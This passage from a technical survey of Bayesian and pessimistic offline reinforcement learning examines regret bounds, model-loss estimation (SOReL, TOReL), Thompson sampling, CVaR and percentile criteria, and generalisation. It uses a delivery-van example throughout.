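I(π) = E over models θ, E over visits (s,a) of [ KL(true outcome of (s,a), outcome predicted by θ) ].

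The models are drawn from the posterior, an outcome is a reward and next state, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The visits are those π would make in the true environment. Fellows and colleagues define the weights through a two-stage random draw, but the sum simplifies to the ordinary discounted share of visits.

Their first theorem states that

true regret ≤ 2R · √(1 − e^(−I/(1−γ))),

where I is the largest loss of any policy and R is the range of rewards divided by 1−γ. The Bayesian policy can do worse than the best one only if the posterior overvalues the first or undervalues the second. Its regret is therefore at most twice the posterior's largest error in valuing any policy. That error is at most R times the average total-variation distance between true and predicted histories. An inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber bounds this distance by a Kullback–Leibler distance, which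 is the sum of the distances at each step.

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, R is 10. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only when I is below 0.029, and I has to be about 0.00006 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.5.

The maximum over policies makes this condition demanding. A pessimistic learner needs accurate estimates only along the best policy's path, because penalties keep it away from everything else. A learner without penalties may go wherever the posterior is too favourable, so its model has to be accurate there too.

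### The 1/√N rate and its assumptions

The second theorem shows how fast regret falls. For a model with d parameters and a sufficiently large number of records N, the expected true regret is at most

2R · √(1 − e^(−c·d/((1−γ)N))),

where c is a constant that depends on the problem. For large N this shrinks as 1/√N, which is the best possible rate for models of this kind. It relies on the following assumptions.

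- Some setting of the parameters reproduces the true dynamics exactly.
- The likelihood of the data changes smoothly with the parameters.
- There are finitely many best settings, and the expected log-likelihood curves downward in every direction around each of them.
- The prior is continuous and rules out no setting.
- Averages over the dataset converge to averages over the policy's own visits.

Fellows and colleagues describe these conditions as relatively mild, but the last one amounts to a coverage condition. If the records contain no garage visits, the posterior for the garage may stay equal to the prior however large N becomes. The first theorem also considers every policy, and a single dataset cannot match the visits of all of them. It would be enough if no policy, good or bad, visited any pair more than C times as often as the dataset does. Each policy's loss would then be at most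 C times the loss on the dataset's distribution, because the Kullback–Leibler distance is never negative, and the regret would be of order R·√(C·d/((1−γ)N)).

The third assumption is hard to reconcile with neural networks. Fellows and colleagues apply the theorem to networks with smooth activation functions, but they expect many of the parameters to be redundant. If changing a redundant parameter leaves every prediction the same, the likelihood is flat along a continuous line of best settings.

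The theorem also doesn't give the constant c or a threshold for "sufficiently large" N, so it isn't a finite-sample guarantee. With c = 1, a thousand parameters and γ = 0.9, the bound stays above the largest possible regret until there are about 35,000 records. Fellows and colleagues interpret this plateau as a minimum amount of data that a learner needs before it benefits, but the regret itself could be falling even where the upper bound is flat.

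If no setting of the model reproduces the true dynamics, the proof gives a weaker bound. Inside the exponential, d²/N replaces d/N, and there is an added term for the model's smallest achievable error, which doesn't shrink with more data. The formula printed in the theorem is different, and would exceed the largest possible regret even with a perfect model and unlimited data.

### Estimating a distance from the unknown truth

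The PIL compares the model with the true dynamics, which are unknown. For models that predict a Gaussian distribution with known noise, it equals the squared error of the posterior's average prediction plus the variance of the individual models' predictions around that average, both divided by twice the noise variance. Fellows and colleagues estimate the error from the dataset and the variance from the disagreement within an ensemble.

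The error estimate has two weaknesses. Each record contains a single outcome rather than the mean outcome, so noise adds 1/2 to the estimate for each predicted number even when the model is perfect. This hardly matters for the deterministic robots in the tests. More seriously, the estimate averages over states in the dataset, whereas the theorem concerns states that a new policy would visit. Ensemble disagreement can reveal missing data, but only if the models disagree where they are wrong.

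Fellows and colleagues choose the model's settings to minimise the estimated loss while keeping its two parts roughly equal. The parts should balance because, if the truth were one more draw from the posterior, its expected squared distance from the posterior mean would equal the posterior variance. An error of 0.40 with a variance of 0.02 therefore means the ensemble is far too confident.

### SOReL and TOReL

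These estimates address a practical weakness of offline learning. For most methods, researchers choose settings by testing policies in the environment, as Rigter and colleagues did for 1R2R. The SOReL (Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning) algorithm by Fellows and colleagues avoids such tests.

1. Train an ensemble of models, and choose its settings by the estimated PIL.
2. Train a policy on simulated episodes, each of which uses one model from the ensemble. The policy is a recurrent network, so it can respond to what has happened earlier in the episode.
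3. Predict the policy's return by the median over the simulated episodes.
4. Choose the settings of the policy training that give the highest prediction.

The last step again picks the highest of several noisy estimates, so the chosen estimate may be too high. In the experiments, however, SOReL's errors on small datasets were mostly underestimates.

Fellows and colleagues tested SOReL on five simulated tasks with three seeds, using datasets they had collected to include poor, medium and expert behaviour. They compared its predictions with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a given policy's value by repeated backups on the dataset. To make the comparison fair, they erased the policy's memory at every step. SOReL had a lower average absolute error than FQE on both reported tasks. On Hopper, its error was 70, against 550 for FQE. On HalfCheetah, counting only dataset sizes at which the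 two parts of the PIL were in balance, it was 120 against 470.

On small HalfCheetah datasets the two parts were out of balance, which was a correct sign that the prediction shouldn't be trusted. On Hopper they were in balance, but the range of predicted returns stayed wide, so a cautious owner would still have waited for more data. The broad datasets made the task easier, and the results don't show how well this sign works when the data lacks important actions.

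TOReL (Tuning for Offline Reinforcement Learning) uses the same predictions to choose settings for other algorithms. The predictions only have to rank the settings correctly, so the predicted returns need not be accurate. Predicted and true returns had a strong, statistically significant positive correlation in 18 of 28 tests. The result depended heavily on the algorithm. It held in seven of eight tests for ReBRAC, a method that stays close to the recorded actions, but in only two of eight for IQL. For one model-based method on Walker2D, the correlation was significantly negative. In the ten tests that included FQE, TOReL had six strong correlations and FQE had four.

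A method that tunes ReBRAC's settings by live trials needed between 5,000 and 36,000 interactions to match TOReL on four tasks. On Walker2D, it did not match TOReL within its budget. The comparison of settings has no error bars because repeating about 2,000 experiments would have taken too many resources.

### A Bayesian bound that needs only the best policy's data

Judging a policy by Bayesian regret instead of true regret weakens the coverage condition. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, analyse Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and follows the best policy for that model. In the van example it drives with probability 0.7. They prove that its expected regret over an episode of H steps is at most

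Σₕ Γₕ · √Iₕ + 2δH².

Here Iₕ is the information that one more record of the best action at step h would give about the unknown parameters, Γₕ converts information into value, and δ is a small probability of failure. If the dataset already covers the best actions well, another record would add little information, so the regret is small. With N records and a coverage coefficient C, the bound is of order √(C/N).

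Coverage of the best policy is enough for Thompson sampling, even though it has no penalties, because the policy it draws has, given the data, the same probability distribution as the true best policy. The drawn policy therefore visits the same places on average. Hu and colleagues define C accordingly, as an average over the posterior in which each candidate environment has its own best policy.

For linear models with d features, the bound becomes √(C·d³H³/N), leaving out constants and logarithms. With C = 10, d = 10 and H = 20, an accuracy of 0.5 would take about 320 million records. The policy that maximises average return over the posterior has the lowest Bayesian regret of any policy, so the bound also applies to it. In the van example, Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of 1.68, compared with 1.5 for driving.

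The theorem gives the same offline bound for Thompson sampling and for choosing by lower confidence bound. The methods differ if the agent can keep learning after deployment. An agent that always chooses by lower confidence bound may never try a good action that has few records, and its total regret can then grow linearly with time. An agent that uses Thompson sampling sometimes tries the action and learns from the result.

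### Between the average and the worst case

An owner who wants more caution than the posterior average provides, but doesn't want to plan for the worst model, can use a percentile criterion. This maximises the value that the policy reaches with posterior probability 1−δ. Driving scores 1 at δ = 0.2 and 9 at δ = 0.4. The score at δ = 0.4 would still be 9 if driving led to bankruptcy under the bad model.

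Researchers often approximate this criterion by a worst case over a set that contains the true model with probability 1−δ. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, criticise this approximation as too conservative because the policy may also do well under many models outside the set. The probability that its performance falls below the worst-case value may therefore be much smaller than δ.

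Their alternative draws N candidate transition models from the belief at every step, ranks them by the value they predict, and uses the k-th lowest. This gives the posterior average when N = k = 1 and approaches the worst case as N grows with k fixed at 1. For driving, N = 2 and k = 1 give a value of 0.49 × 9 + 0.51 × 1 = 4.92. Raising k to 2 gives 8.28, which is more optimistic than the average, so the user has to choose k with care.

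One advantage of ranking by value is that it doesn't penalise harmless disagreement. If the candidates disagree only about which of two equally good states comes next, they all predict the same value, but a penalty based on the spread of predicted states would still lower it. Guo and colleagues prove that the backup converges and that the value falls as N increases and rises as k increases. Their algorithm clearly beat the previous best on 9 of 18 standard robot datasets.

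*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) introduces PhyB, which keeps the k models that predict the lowest values q and weights them in proportion to e^(−q/λ). PhyB thus weights models the way entropic risk weights bad outcomes. Suppose that, in an ensemble of ten models, seven predict a value of 9 for driving and three predict 1. With k = 5 and λ = 4, PhyB values driving at 1.66. As λ grows, the weights even out and the value rises towards 4.2.

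Lin and colleagues call PhyB's value a strict lower bound on the true return if the ensemble contains the true model. Their theorem doesn't support this, because even under that condition it allows an overestimate of λγ·log k/(1−γ). With λ = 1, k = 5 and γ = 0.9, that is 14.5 on a scale from −10 to 10. The van example also contradicts the claim, because PhyB's value of 1.66 is too high if driving is really worth 1.

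The limit of 4.2 is the CVaR over models at α = 0.5. At this level the owner would choose the garage, and driving becomes the better choice only when α exceeds 0.8. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR over models at every step and study what happens as the data grow. (They write 1−α for what is α here.) For a fixed policy in a tabular problem, each backup is too low by an average of about

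γ · (standard deviation of the next value) · k_α / √n,

where n is the number of records of the pair and k_α depends only on the risk level. At α = 0.1, k_α is 1.755. For the worn van, the next value has a standard deviation of 1.37, so the backup is too low by about 0.22 after 100 records and 0.022 after 10,000. This has the same form as a Bernstein penalty, so CVaR over the posterior is approximately the pessimism of the tabular proofs, with α setting its strength. The estimate also has a random error, so at α = 0.1 a single backup comes out below the true one about 96% of the time.

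The table below compares the objectives by how they value driving. The owner should drive only if this value is above 6.

| Objective | Value of driving | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 6.6 | Bayesian regret of order √(C/N); true regret of order 1/√N for large N |
| Lower of two sampled models | 4.92 | Convergence, and the effect of N and k |
| CVaR over models, α = 0.5 | 4.2 | Size of the bias for a fixed policy and large N |
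| PhyB, k = 5 of 10, λ = 4 | 1.66 | Limit on overestimation |
| Percentile, δ = 0.2 | 1 | Valid lower bound, if computed from a set that contains the truth |
| Worst case | 1 | Finite-sample suboptimality bounds for tabular sets that shrink with data |

Finite-sample regret bounds exist for the two extremes, the posterior average and the worst case. Wang and Zhou also prove regret bounds, but for learning through live interaction.

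### When lower confidence bounds are a poor choice

In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) argue against choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound when the goal is low Bayesian regret. They study linear bandits, where each action has known features and its reward depends on unknown parameters shared by all actions.

Choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound can lead to large regret, because regret depends on how much better the alternatives might have been. For example, if one action is worth 2 for certain and another is worth either 11 or 1, the first has the higher lower bound. But choosing the first can lead to a regret of 9, while choosing the second leads to a regret of at most 1.

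The best policy may also be randomised. Suppose exactly one of two actions pays 1, with equal probability, and the other pays 0. Always taking the same action has a regret of 1 with probability 1/2. Choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of 1/2 whichever action pays, so it is better when the regret bound must hold with high posterior probability. Most earlier Bayesian methods for offline problems considered only deterministic policies. Petrik and colleagues also allow randomised ones in their algorithm, BRMOB. They prove an upper bound on its regret and a matching lower bound, and report that it outperforms earlier methods in experiments.

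One argument for pessimism is that the worst-case optimality results of Jin and colleagues and of Rashidinejad and colleagues don't require a prior. Suppose action A has succeeded in 240 of 400 trials and action B in all four of its trials. With a uniform prior, B's expected success rate is 0.83 and A's is 0.60, so a Bayesian picks B. If actions with such short perfect records have usually just been lucky, the uniform prior is wrong and the Bayesian will lose on average by picking B. A firm with records of many similar actions can check this and fit its prior to the results, but a firm facing an unfamiliar decision has more reason to rely on the lower confidence bound.

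### Generalising to unseen states and actions

In a large problem almost every state is new, so the learner has to generalise from similar records, and it can fail even if its function class contains the right answer. Ruosong Wang, Dean Foster and Sham Kakade proved in 2020 that offline learning can require a number of records exponential in the horizon even when every policy's Q-function is linear in known features and the data cover all directions of the feature space. This can happen because each backup passes on the errors of the previous one and may amplify them. In a 20-step problem whose returns span a range of 20, an error of 0.001 that doubles at every step exceeds that range after 15 steps. Theorems such as that of Xie and colleagues avoid this by also assuming that the function class is closed under backups, meaning it can represent the result of every backup exactly.

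These conditions concern the critic, but Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026) show in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* that the actor can fail even when the critic is accurate. The practical algorithm of Xie and colleagues updates the policy separately in each state, by multiplying the probability of each action a by e^(ηf(s,a)), where f is the pessimistic critic and η is a step size. A neural actor shares its parameters across states, so changing the policy in one state also changes it in others. The natural extension to such an actor chooses the parameters that give the best average improvement over the states in the dataset.

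Suppose the actor has to take the same action in states X and Y. Action one is better by 1 in X, and action two is better by 1 in Y. If X makes up 75% of the dataset, the actor learns to take action one. But if a good policy would spend 75% of its time in Y, action one is worse than action two by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average over the states that policy visits. Coverage doesn't prevent this, because gains in some states cancel losses in others, and the balance depends on how often each state occurs. The actor in this example is too crude, but Li and colleagues construct a problem where the actor is flexible enough to follow the critic and the update still loses at least 1/2 in every round after the first, even with unlimited data.

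Two proposed updates do have guarantees. The first uses least squares to fit a parameter change that predicts each action's advantage over the current policy. Squared errors can't cancel, so the squared error along a good policy's path is at most C times the squared error on the dataset. The second minimises the worst average error over all ways of reweighting the dataset by factors between 0 and C. This is a CVaR problem, because the dual formula for CVaR at level 1/C uses the same weights. The reweighting protects against not knowing which states a good policy visits, but the objective is still average return.

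For both updates, the actor's statistical error is of order √(C/N). The bounds also contain an optimisation error, which shrinks with more rounds of training, and an error that remains if the actor can't follow the critic. The bounds assume a method for computing pessimistic critics is available, and they require policies with smooth, explicit action probabilities. This excludes diffusion policies like the one in RAMAC.

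### Policies that adapt after deployment

A policy does not need to adapt after deployment when the dynamics are known, but when they are uncertain, a good policy should adapt because what it observes is evidence about which model is true. Dibya Ghosh and co-authors made this argument in 2021 for agents that face new environments and in 2022 for offline learning.

Suppose that action one gives a reward of 1 every month under one model and nothing under the other, action two does the reverse, and both models are equally likely. With γ = 0.9, a policy without memory earns 5 on average. A policy that tries action one for a month and switches if it earns nothing gets 10 under one model and 9 under the other. It does better both on average and in the worst case, so caution is no reason to avoid adapting.

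Fellows and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history for this reason. SOReL keeps the same model for a full simulated episode, so its recurrent policy can learn to identify the model and respond. The nested objectives of Guo and colleagues and Wang and Zhou effectively draw a new model at every step, so past rewards give no information about the next draw. In the example, every policy would appear to be worth 5. Separate draws keep the backup simple, as rectangular sets do, but they remove the benefit of learning after deployment.

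### Generalising to new environments

In a different kind of problem, the firm has records from several towns and wants a policy for a town where it has none. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this zero-shot generalisation. (Fellows and colleagues use "zero-shot" for deployment without trial runs in the same environment.)

Pooling all the records may fail. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), a thesis on the same work, explains that pooled data without labels look like data from a single environment that averages the real ones. Suppose a shortcut in town A always leads to the market, where nothing sells. In town B the shortcut is a dead end, but vans that reach the market by another road earn 10. If each town supplies half the records, the shortcut seems to reach the market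 half the time, and the market seems to pay 5. The shortcut therefore appears to be worth 2.5, although it is worth nothing in either town, and more records wouldn't correct the error.

The algorithms PERM (pessimistic empirical risk minimisation) and PPPO (pessimistic proximal policy optimisation) keep track of which environment each record came from. They evaluate policies pessimistically within each environment and search for one that does well across all of them. The bound on suboptimality has one part that depends on the number of environments and another that depends on how well the data cover the best policy. If the data come from ten towns, a million extra records from those towns can reduce only the second part. The theorems also assume that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the old ones, so they don't apply to a firm that expands from flat towns into the mountains.

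### Adding bad luck or changed dynamics

All of these regret and generalisation bounds are for average return. CVaR appears in two of the analyses, but neither use protects against randomness in the environment. Wang and Zhou apply it to uncertainty about the model, and the actor update uses it to handle unknown visits.

The first theorem of Fellows and colleagues should extend to static CVaR, although there seems to be no published version. Consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If two distributions of histories differ by a total-variation distance D, the variational formula shows that their CVaRs differ by at most H·D/α. The rest of the proof is unchanged. A policy that maximises static CVaR under the posterior's predictions would therefore have a true regret, measured in CVaR, of at most

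(2H/α) · √(1 − e^(−L)),

where L is the largest total PIL that any policy accumulates over an episode. If L shrinks as 1/N, α = 0.05 requires about 400 times as many records as the mean, the same ratio as in the static bound of Wang and colleagues. The extension doesn't work for nested CVaR, because two models can predict almost identical histories and still give very different nested values, as the two-state example showed.

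This argument doesn't cover changed dynamics, since L measures the distance to the environment that produced the dataset. The zero-shot bounds allow the environment to change, but they average over the possible changes, so a policy trained on ten towns may do well in most new ones and badly in the hilliest.
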